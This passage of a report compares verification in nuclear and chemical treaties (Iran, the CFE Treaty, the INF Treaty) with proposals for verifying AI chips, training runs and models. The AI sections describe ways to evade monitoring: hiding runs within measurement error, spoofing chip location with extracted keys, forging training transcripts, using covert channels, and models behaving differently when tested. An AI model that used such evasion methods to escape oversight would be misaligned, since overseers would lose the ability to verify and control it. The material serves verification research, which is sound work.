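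A second investigation followed a burglary on 31 January 2018, when Israeli agents cut open safes in a Tehran warehouse and took 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs from Iran's nuclear archive. This account comes from FDD (2019), an American think tank that campaigns for a hard line on Iran, but the IAEA did its own checks on the places it later investigated. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the agency's conclusions about four of them.

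| Place | What the IAEA thinks happened there | What inspectors could still find |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Workers drilled uranium metal to make flakes for chemical processing | Iran levelled the site in 2003 and 2004, so the IAEA saw no point in another visit |
| Varamin | A pilot plant processed uranium ore from 1999 to 2003 | Iran demolished most buildings in 2004; samples in 2020 contained processed uranium |
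| Marivan | Explosive experiments prepared for the use of neutron detectors | Samples in 2020 contained uranium |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored nuclear material or contaminated equipment | Iran scraped the ground from November 2018; samples in February 2019 contained several types of uranium |

Using environmental sampling, inspectors found traces even at Varamin 16 years after the demolition, and at Turquzabad after somebody had scraped the soil. But the traces could not show where the material had gone. The IAEA believes that some containers left Turquzabad intact in 2018 for an unknown destination. Iran says that workers dismantled all of them on the spot, but it has not shown the agency the remains.

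Iran denies that it did any undeclared nuclear work at these places and has suggested that saboteurs contaminated them. The IAEA does not accept this. In a May 2025 report, it concluded that three of the places were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* says that the agency directly linked the four places to nuclear material missing elsewhere in Iran for the first time.

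In 2022 Iran dissolved old uranium waste and scrap from a laboratory in Tehran, and inspectors measured less uranium than Iran had declared. Iran corrected the records of the plant that dissolved the material, which balanced them but moved the discrepancy to the laboratory's records. If the waste had contained less uranium than Iran claimed two decades earlier, more of the uranium from experiments in the 1990s was unaccounted for. The IAEA says measurement errors cannot explain the difference, but Iran disputes the calculation.

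The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* points out that the IAEA found clear past violations but no evidence of a current secret programme, so these findings don't show that Iran was building a bomb in 2025.

For years, the IAEA had been able to see less and less of Iran's current activities. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early design information. Inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, so they no longer knew how many Iran had. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors, which its agreement formally allowed. Inspectors could still measure declared uranium, and before June 2025 they visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

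On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, agreed in September on steps for the inspectors' return, and cancelled that agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

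The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) shows how much the agency no longer knows about Iran's nuclear program. Iran has 22 declared nuclear facilities, and the attacks of June 2025 did not affect 13 of them. Inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power station, so they have no access to the other undamaged facilities or to the bombed ones. Before the attacks, the agency had checked 432.9 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of 60 percent enriched uranium and estimated the rest. It now cannot say how much uranium Iran has or where it is. Satellite images had shown regular traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

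Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Because the size of Iran's centrifuge stock is unknown and about ten bombs' worth of uranium is unaccounted for, inspectors cannot rule out that Iran is enriching uranium there or somewhere else.

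Diplomacy has not restored access. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). Twenty-three members voted in favour, according to *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (bne IntelliNews, 2026). Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month. In November the IAEA repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

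Iran replies that it cannot allow normal inspections while the American president threatens to bomb the sites. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iran also fears that inspectors will pass on information, especially since the United States began offering up to $20 million for details of Iran's nuclear programme.

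This is an extreme form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. An inspector who confirms where the uranium is stored also shows an attacker where to strike. Iran would therefore have a reason to keep inspectors out even if all the uranium were still in its containers. If it had moved the uranium to a secret plant, it would have that reason and a stronger one, so outsiders cannot tell from its refusal which is true.

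### Two disputes about what counts

States can also disagree about whether an item belongs in the declaration. Before signing the CFE Treaty in November 1990, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covers. This was legal, and Western satellites could follow much of it, but the Soviet Union could have moved the equipment back.

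The Soviet Union also relabelled equipment that stayed. It transferred three army divisions to the navy as coastal defence forces, then argued that their tanks did not count because the treaty did not limit naval forces. All the other members disagreed, and the US Senate would not consider the treaty until the matter was settled. In June 1991 Moscow agreed to make up for the relabelled equipment with cuts elsewhere, and separately promised to destroy or convert 14,500 items east of the Urals.

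The first exchange of data had exposed the problem, because other governments could compare the Soviet figures with their own intelligence. Inspectors could not have settled the dispute, because everyone agreed that the tanks were there and disagreed only about whether the treaty limited them.

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty was about the range of one Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials concluded from flight tests that it could fly further than 500 km, which put it under the treaty's ban. In their account, Russia first tested it to a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test might have looked legal by itself, but together they showed that a missile with a banned range could be fired from a mobile launcher.

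Russia first denied that any such missile existed. After the United States published its name in 2017, Russia said its range was only 480 km. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow. American officials did not attend because a missile's range cannot be judged from its container. Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, mainly by placing missile defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles.

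Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should take such complaints to a treaty's commission early and in private, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public. This is sensible, but it might not have saved this treaty. The United States raised the missile privately with Russia in 2013, a year before accusing it publicly, without resolving the dispute. If Russia had decided it wanted the missile, more private talks would have made little difference.

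### What opened each case

| Case | First strong evidence | Source | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspections after a lost war, guided by intelligence | Outside | About 10 years of secret work, then 7 to reconstruct it |
| North Korea | Plutonium with the wrong dates | Inside the declaration | Months to expose, never resolved |
| South Africa | The state revealed its own bombs | The state itself | 2 years to check the material, 19 for the final conclusion |
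| Syria | Gaps in the declaration, then sarin attacks | Inside, then outside | Unresolved after 13 years |
| Iran | Exiles' revelations, then a stolen archive | Outside, with a later gap in the accounts | Samples up to 17 years after the work ended |
| CFE equipment | Soviet figures that did not match Western intelligence | Both | 7 months to settle |
| 9M729 missile | Flight tests | Outside | More than 5 years of talks, then collapse |

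Inspectors exposed two of the four states with undeclared nuclear or chemical programmes, North Korea and Syria, by finding that a declaration contradicted itself or the physical evidence. Each had declared a large part of its programme and hidden the rest. North Korea's hidden plutonium had passed through the same building as its declared plutonium and left traces. Iraq's undeclared uranium-enrichment magnets had no connection to its declared reactors, so the accounts of those reactors did not reveal them.

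Inspectors therefore seem most likely to detect a false declaration when the secret activity shares buildings, material or staff with the declared one. When a state keeps the two apart, an outside source has to supply the first clue, but inspectors are still needed to confirm it. At Turquzabad, the IAEA's samples proved that uranium had been present, which the papers Israel stole from Iran had not done by themselves.

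Inspectors also found problems in declarations much faster than they resolved them. They discovered within months that North Korea's declared history was false, but more than 30 years later nobody outside the country knows how much plutonium it had hidden. Inspectors got the fullest answers from South Africa, which had decided to give up its bombs, from post-war Iraq, and from Syria after Assad. None of those governments was still trying to protect the programme under inspection, although Iraq took years to reach that point.

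### The secrets that nobody found

This list includes only secrets that were later discovered. Baker finds that the strongest widely used system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, while older safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. But a system would also have no known failures if a few states had deceived it and never been discovered.

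Any estimate of the number of hidden cases depends on how often such secrets come out, which nobody can measure. Suppose historians know of five serious omissions. If 90 percent of such secrets eventually surface, there is probably no more than one other, but if only half do, there are about five others.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Iraq lost a war, Syria's Assad lost power, and Iran had a determined enemy with excellent spies. A state with a stable government and no such enemy could keep a similar secret much longer, so the cases probably make discovery look more likely than it is. They may also make cheating look more common than it is, since historians write far more about Iraq than about the dozens of countries whose declarations were true.

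Undeclared sites can go undiscovered for years, so recent years appear to have had fewer of them than they did. Varamin stopped work in 2003, but a historian counting undeclared nuclear sites in 2015 would probably have left it out.

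## AI proposals: declaring chips, data centres, training runs and models

AI chips and data centres are physical objects, so a state could list them much as it lists missiles and bases. Training runs and models are harder to list, because a finished run leaves little behind except the model, which is a computer file. Most proposals therefore start with the chips and use them to infer what a state has trained. Some of the parts needed for such a system are on sale today, but nobody has assembled a complete one and tested it against a determined cheat.

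### Chips that log their own work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for detecting large training runs that break agreed rules. Many later designs build on this scheme.

A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, often hundreds of billions of them. Software built into each chip would pause it at random moments, copy the weights in its memory and record a hash of them. A hash is the kind of digital fingerprint that Philippe and colleagues proposed for North Korea's list. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

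The developer would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of saved versions of the model. For each hash that inspectors find on a chip, the developer would have to supply the transcript of the run that produced those weights. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would repeat only a few stretches, starting from one saved version, training it on the recorded data and checking whether the result is close to the next saved version. They would do this on a trusted cluster, a small set of isolated computers that both sides have secured, so that the developer's data and weights stay secret.

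Inspectors would pick chips at random from a directory that lists the owner of every AI chip. The owner could let the inspectors into the data centre or send the chips to a neutral site. The inspectors would check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

The number of checks inspectors need depends mainly on what share of the owner's chips a forbidden run would use. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10^25 operations with top chips of 2023. Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to check some 770 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of finding evidence on at least one. They would need 24,300 checks for a run the size of GPT-3's in 2020, about 3 × 10^23 operations, and 60 for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. These figures are for runs that reach twice the agreed limit, because weights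 recorded before a run passes the limit don't prove a violation.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch training runs of 10^25 operations worldwide, assuming 10 million chips. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate now looks optimistic. The number of checks rises in proportion to the number of chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shipped nearly 4 million data centre processors in 2023 alone.

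Parts of the scheme already exist. Some chips accept only built-in software that the manufacturer has signed, and Nvidia once used such software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its processors. But checking transcripts is still a research problem. A developer might forge a transcript that leads to the recorded weights, and a state might spend more on the forgery than on the original run. The known tests are rules of thumb, and researchers have defeated some of them.

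Shavit also found no simple way to tell AI training from other uses of the same chips, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips that the owner let them monitor.

### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND, would have companies and states declare which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for. "Large" here means thousands of chips working for several months. Suppose a company declares that it owns one data centre and spent the spring training one model there. Inspectors would have to confirm that:

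- the chips really did train that model, in the declared way
- the model follows the rules, for example by passing a required safety test
- the same chips did no other large job
- the company has no other large group of chips

Inspectors would test whether a declaration is correct by checking that the chips trained the declared model, and whether it is complete by looking for undeclared jobs and chips. Testing the model itself has no real equivalent at a missile base, where inspectors only had to count and identify what was there.

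A cheater will exploit the weakest check, so excellent tests of declared models are of little use if nobody looks for hidden chips. A cheater could also exceed the overall limit by combining two amounts of computing that are each just under it, one from spare time on declared chips and one from hidden chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

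To declare how it uses its chips, a company has to report its weights, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. The company would therefore enter them into an information barrier that runs the agreed tests. A list of data centres is less sensitive. It could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the same was true of the lists of nuclear bases that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged.

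### Accounting for the operations

Compute accounting is a way to look for undeclared jobs on declared chips. Inspectors estimate how much computation the chips could have done and subtract what the declared jobs needed, which resembles the IAEA's material balance.

Take a data centre with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 percent of their top speed. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they can do

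100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,600,000 ≈ 10^26 operations

If the declared jobs also add up to 10^26, the totals match. But if inspectors can measure the total only to within 5 percent, about 5 × 10^24 operations a month could go to a secret job undetected. DeepSeek-R1, a prominent Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The operator could hide a run of that size within one month's measurement error. Hiding a run of 10^26 operations the same way would take about 19 months.

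The assumption of 40 percent could distort the estimate more than the measuring error does. If the operator's engineers reach 50 percent without disclosing it, the chips do 1.3 × 10^26 operations, and inspectors who assume 40 percent will miss more than 2 × 10^25 of them. If the inspectors assume 50 percent to be safe, an honest operator who reaches 40 percent will seem to be hiding that many.

Baker and colleagues suggest assuming high efficiency and helping honest operators reach it. One way they describe to rely less on this assumption is that inspectors could measure how much electricity the chips use and convert it into operations. But the conversion depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the speed of the chip. Training software also often repeats calculations instead of storing their results, so even an honest developer does more operations than the declared model strictly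 needs.

Alternatively, inspectors could check that the pattern of power use over time matches the declared job. A cheat might then run the job in fewer hours while imitating its usual power pattern, but nobody yet knows how practical that is.

Electricity meters exist, but there is no reliable way to calculate a number of operations from their readings. Baker and colleagues think external sensors are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. That share becomes more dangerous as the number of chips grows and developers learn to train the same model with fewer operations.

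### Finding the chips

Compute accounting works only for chips that inspectors know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways of confirming where those chips are. Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

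Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. MIRI's *Summary* of the report likens this to inspections under START and says it could begin almost immediately with current technology. The main drawback is political, since the host has to let foreigners into some of its most valuable buildings.

Alternatively, chips could prove their location remotely. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 km of the server. Inspectors can use several servers to narrow down the area without entering the country, and they learn only roughly where the chip is.

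The weakness is that a state could extract the secret key from a chip, put it in a cheap device near the server, and use the chip somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before this method could work against a state. Only chips with the right equipment could reply, so older chips would need an added processor or a visit from inspectors.

Neither method will catch an unlisted chip, so inspectors also have to track chips from the factory. This should be easier than tracking nuclear equipment. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes a registry with a unique number for every advanced chip, random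 audits of chip owners, and an international agency to check that states enforce the rules. States without approved rules could not import advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join. Export controls on chips already exist, but the registry and the agency do not.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. A search for a single enormous data centre could miss a state that trained a model across 20 ordinary ones.

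### Gathering the chips into monitored sites

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, also from MIRI, would ban almost all large groups of chips outside monitored sites, which would make hidden chips easier to recognise. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead it and form its first governing council.

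The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Finding such a set anywhere else would be enough to show a violation, as finding an untagged missile would be under Fetter and Garwin's proposal. Governments would look for existing chips using company reports, intelligence, electricity records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

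The limit of 16 chips makes sense for the upper threshold, because at the speeds in the earlier example, 16 chips would need about five years to do 10^24 operations. But they would pass 10^22 in 18 days, so inspectors who knew only where larger groups of chips were could not enforce the lower threshold. A state that linked 100 groups of 16 chips without losing any speed could also reach 10^24 in 18 days.

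Compute accounting would not be precise enough inside the monitored sites, because inspectors would have to measure a month's work to within 1 percent to notice an extra 10^24 operations in the data centre with 100,000 chips. The draft would instead start with checks on whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and would at first give inspectors continuous physical access.

Scher and Thiergart describe one promising way to do this, in which engineers divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the much larger amounts of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. The equipment would need only minor changes to existing technology. Another option is to use chips that can run models but cannot train them. MIRI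 notes that companies already sell chips specialised for running models, but a determined state might still be able to train on them.

The draft restricts some AI research as well as chips, because better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. It relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with the research restrictions. These may be the hardest part to verify, since ideas cannot be inventoried. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement and propose introducing it in stages.

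### Six layers and their weaknesses

Baker and colleagues group more than 20 verification methods into six layers. They argue that if developers complete the missing technology, each layer could cover all four checks described earlier, and a state could use several layers in case one failed.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Physical attacks and untrusted manufacturers | Early versions, probably not secure against a state |
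| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Ordinary taps, but no proven way to check the data |
| External sensors | Meters estimate total use, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Small jobs can hide in the error | Meters, but not the full method |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | A state may use few, loyal people | Similar programmes in other industries |
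| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Staff may lie well | Long use in other fields |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states cannot easily check the findings | Existing agencies |

Chips with security features are the most widespread of the new tools. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, an outsider can already verify that a processor is, for example, a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. A related feature, confidential computing, runs a program in a protected area where even the machine's owner should not be able to see or change it. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

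Such features would have to withstand a government with unlimited physical access to the chip, but they were not built for that. Researchers with small budgets have broken similar features from leading companies. Replacing 4 million flawed chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate taps and sensors avoid this problem because states can design them for security alone and add them to existing chips. But they observe the chip from outside, so inspectors have to infer what it did. Both sides would also have to check the devices for tampering, as with warhead detectors.

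The verification layers that rely on people could start soonest. Hundreds of people work on a leading model, and published contributor lists name 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers by having a company regularly send many employees to a building that the inspectors control, all for the same length of time, so that nobody can tell who reported something.

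Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, but whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence seem less independent than that. A state that kept a secret project small and staffed it with loyal people would weaken all three at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that companies may need fewer people as AI takes over engineering, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

### A sealed room in a rival's data centre

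Most of these designs need some equipment that both sides trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, tries to avoid chips that both sides have to trust. This is because saboteurs can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. In this design, each side trusts only its own computers, and both inspect the simple parts that connect them, such as an optical splitter, in which fused glass fibres send the light from one cable into two.

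Suppose a user asks a model in the data centre a question. The question and the answer both cross a cable where the inspectors have installed a tap. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic and sends out only the hashes. A splitter gives the host a copy of whatever the tap sends, so the host can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap has leaked nothing else. The host keeps the original traffic.

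Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The host must bring the matching traffic and the model into a sealed room inside the data centre, where the host, the inspectors and a third party each have their own computers. Each set of computers checks the traffic against the hash, runs the model again on the same question and compares the answers. Software then checks whether the agreement allowed this use. The result leaves the room only if it is the same on all the computers, and both sides see it.

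If the host cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the second run gives a different answer, the host may have lied or a technical fault may have occurred. The two sides would need to agree on how to investigate, which the paper leaves open. They would also have to limit how many faults they tolerate, because the inspectors' computer could be rigged to give wrong results, each leaking one bit of secret information.

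A tap could also hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light pulses. To prevent this, the host's equipment would receive each outgoing message and send it again with fresh pulses. The inspectors would get a copy back to check that the host had not changed it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway of this kind, with a method for generating random numbers together.

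If 300 of these random checks find no false records, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the records are false. With 3,000 such checks, they can be equally confident that less than 0.1 percent are false. Even 1 percent of the work in the data centre with 100,000 chips would be 10^24 operations a month, the draft agreement's limit for a whole training run. As in the earlier sampling examples, these confidence levels assume that a check always detects a false record. A host could also practise evading the checks on its own copy of the whole system.

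The design suits question-answering better than training. A few hundred chips can answer questions with little traffic to the outside, but a large training run requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. For training, inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the much faster cables inside it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the outside connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price, and taps on the internal ones between 0.2 and 1.5 percent.

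A host might also run a secret job and send the results past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya would use jamming and filters to make such channels too slow to be useful, but no one has yet shown that a whole data centre can be protected this way at a reasonable cost.

Optical splitters and one-way cables are on sale, and stock exchanges already use network taps to record their traffic, but the sealed room and the specialised taps exist only as specifications. The design also depends on repeating a calculation exactly, which requires the host to log details such as how many requests the chips handled together. Cankaya has so far demonstrated exact repetition only on a small model. Cankaya calls the paper a draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. Even if completed, the design would not reveal a data centre that the host had not declared.

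### Why models are harder to list than chips

A state could declare a model by giving the hash of its weights. Inspectors who later found a model with the same hash would know it was the declared one. They could not learn from the hash how many copies existed or where they were. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Shavit acknowledges that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

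Tags like those proposed for missiles would not help verify a declared inventory of models, because anyone who copies a model also copies any mark inside it. Declared inventories of biological weapons have a similar problem because germs multiply.

A list of models would also go out of date quickly. Changing a single weight produces a new hash, so every routine update would need a new declaration. After a model passes its tests, a developer can remove its safeguards with a little extra training, using far fewer operations than the proposals try to detect. The software around a model also determines which tools the model can use. Cankaya therefore suggests that developers commit to hashes of the finished model, the versions saved during training, and the surrounding software.

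Inspectors have to make sure that the model they test is the one people use, since a developer could submit a weaker one for testing. Scher and Thiergart propose running both the tests and the everyday service in protected areas of the chips and comparing the code and weights used in each. Basic versions of this technology exist but may not withstand an attack by a state.

Even if inspectors have the right model, they cannot tell what it will do by looking at the billions of numbers it consists of. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with the radiation readings that INF inspectors used to identify missiles. Experts from both sides can agree on the results of physical measurements like these, but the methods for examining a model's inner workings are not mature enough to allow such agreement.

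Inspectors can give the model tests instead, but a low score may only mean that they asked the wrong questions or that the model behaves differently when people are watching. MIRI says that, as of 2026, AI models' abilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

The most practical approach may be to control where models run instead of counting copies. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of advanced models in a few closely guarded data centres and monitoring everything that leaves. Inspectors would then have only a few buildings to check, and Cankaya's taps could confirm that only approved models ran there. This cannot work for models whose weights are already public, and a single theft of the weights would defeat it.

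### Military AI systems

An army may care less about the size of its rival's models than about whether a drone can choose and attack a target by itself. Chip-based schemes do little to verify this. Baker and colleagues note that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military uses, so their training might fall far below any threshold that inspectors could check.

A declaration would instead have to list types of weapon and say what AI is allowed to control in each. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposes inspecting only the parts of a weapon that AI must not control, which it calls "verification zones". On a drone, AI might be allowed to steer but not to fire. Inspectors would examine the software that releases the weapon and confirm that no AI could send it commands. They would not need to see the navigation system, so the owner could keep more of its secrets.

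CSET also suggests looking for AI chips in the weapon and tracing which parts they control. But a simple AI program can run on an ordinary processor, so finding no AI chip would not prove that the weapon had no AI.

The owner could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. CSET proposes that inspectors record a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the installed code at later visits. A device attached to the weapon could also monitor the faint radiation that electronics give off when they run code, and unusual readings might reveal a change. Hashing is routine in computing, but CSET says all of its proposals need more research to show whether they would work in practice. A hash also shows only what was installed on the day of the visit, so an army could keep the forbidden version on a drive and install it when a war began.

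Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, think it may be too early for arms control on military AI, because governments are still working out how they want to use it. As an alternative, they point to confidence-building measures, in which states tell each other about their military AI research without accepting limits. These measures would require declarations but no inspections, so each state would have to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether a rival's declarations were true.

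## Technical evidence: can AI computing be counted, checked and found?

Since 2025, engineers have built and measured some of the parts that these designs need, usually on one or two servers. The field is still small. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a May workshop on how outsiders can check AI systems without unrestricted access drew a little over 100 researchers and engineers. No test so far has involved an opponent with a state's resources, and nearly all the tests concern declared chips. The evidence on hidden chips is mostly estimates and a few smuggling cases.

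### Running a job again

Inspectors could check a record of an AI model's answers by running the model again on the same questions, but the new answers often differ even when the record is accurate. AI chips add up long lists of numbers and round as they go, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order changes with the type of chip and with how many other requests the chip is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

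The method distinguishes rounding errors from real changes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the inspectors start their random number generators from the same seed, they add the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments, they did more than 98 percent of the time.

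When the tokens differ, the inspectors measure the gap between their totals. Suppose the inspectors' rerun picks "river" with a total of 9.30, while the operator's record has "stream", which gets 9.28 in the rerun. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.02. If "stream" gets only 6.10, the operator probably ran something else. The inspectors average these gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the average from machines they know ran the declared computation.

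Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three public models, two with about 8 billion weights and one with 30 billion, using Nvidia's A100 and H200 chips. For each model, they generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups, four of which were deliberately wrong. The table shows roughly how many tokens the method needed for near-perfect detection with a false alarm rate of at most 1 percent.

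| Change from the declared set-up | 8-billion models | 30-billion model, honest chips of both types |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored less precisely (4 bits each) | 100–500 | A few thousand |
| Wrong random seed | 100–500 | A few thousand |
| Model's working memory stored less precisely | 1,000–5,000 | Detected |
| Randomness setting raised by 10 percent | A few thousand at most | Not reliably detected |

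Inspectors would need only about 5,000 tokens, or roughly a dozen pages of text. The 30-billion-parameter model was harder to check because results from A100s and H200s differed more even when the computation was honest, so the test had to tolerate larger gaps. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps helped. The method also caught even the smallest change when both sides used the same type of chip, so inspectors would do best with one of every type that the host uses.

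They would also need to agree on software. Running the 30-billion-parameter model honestly with another common program produced differences about as large as those from one of the deliberate changes. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main results, and they note that somebody has to decide whether such a difference counts as acceptable noise.

Rerunning answers to check them takes little computing. The operator does no extra computing, and inspectors can process a finished answer three to five times faster than the model wrote it, so checking 1 percent of all answers would take about 0.2 to 0.3 percent as much computing as producing them all. With a mathematical proof that the calculation was correct, inspectors would not have to trust any rerun, but proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about six weeks of computing with current methods.

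False alarms could be a bigger problem than cost. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, inspectors who checked 1,000 honest batches would flag about ten. Some alarms would also be correct but caused by faults rather than cheating. Anthropic's service once had a fault that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the company didn't notice for weeks. An inspector would have been right to flag those answers.

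Karvonen and colleagues tried one deliberate disguise. It made a simpler test little better than guesswork, but their own test still worked. This is encouraging, although they tried only one disguise and chose it themselves. The experiments also covered only models answering questions, so they provide no evidence about checking a training run, where forged records are still an unsolved problem.

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that combines this method with network taps on a rack of H200s. The firm has not reported results from the complete system.

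### Hardware that signs its own records

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that newer chips secure their protected areas by encrypting data before storing it in memory and decrypting it only for the calculation. The chips can also sign a statement of what they have loaded, a process called attestation. Inspectors could use it to confirm that a data centre was running a declared model without seeing the model.

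The UK's AI Security Institute has tried checks of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined. An article on the security site Lawfare argues that such checks improve on human inspectors, who may remember everything they see at a weapons site. Programmers can write code that keeps only the agreed answer, and all the parties can inspect it in advance. The argument holds only if the chip runs the code they inspected. A demonstration among partners does not test that, since none of them wants to compromise the chip's security.

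Lucid Computing, a startup, is setting up a more hostile test. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight Nvidia H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that uses them for its normal work. The equipment is supposed to check where the chips are, whether their work matches a signed list of jobs, and which model they have loaded.

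An added circuit board starts before the rest of the server, checks the server's built-in software and signs the server's power readings. The processors attest to which program and model are running. A special network card limits traffic and records it without keeping its contents. Another computer compares these records with the job list and issues a signed receipt. If the data from one part is false, data from another may reveal it.

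The institute decides how to attack the system and does not show Lucid the plan in advance. The attackers will try to fake chip identities and power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the hardware. The two sides agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. This is the AI test closest to the 1967 weapons trial, in which the plant staff had orders to cheat.

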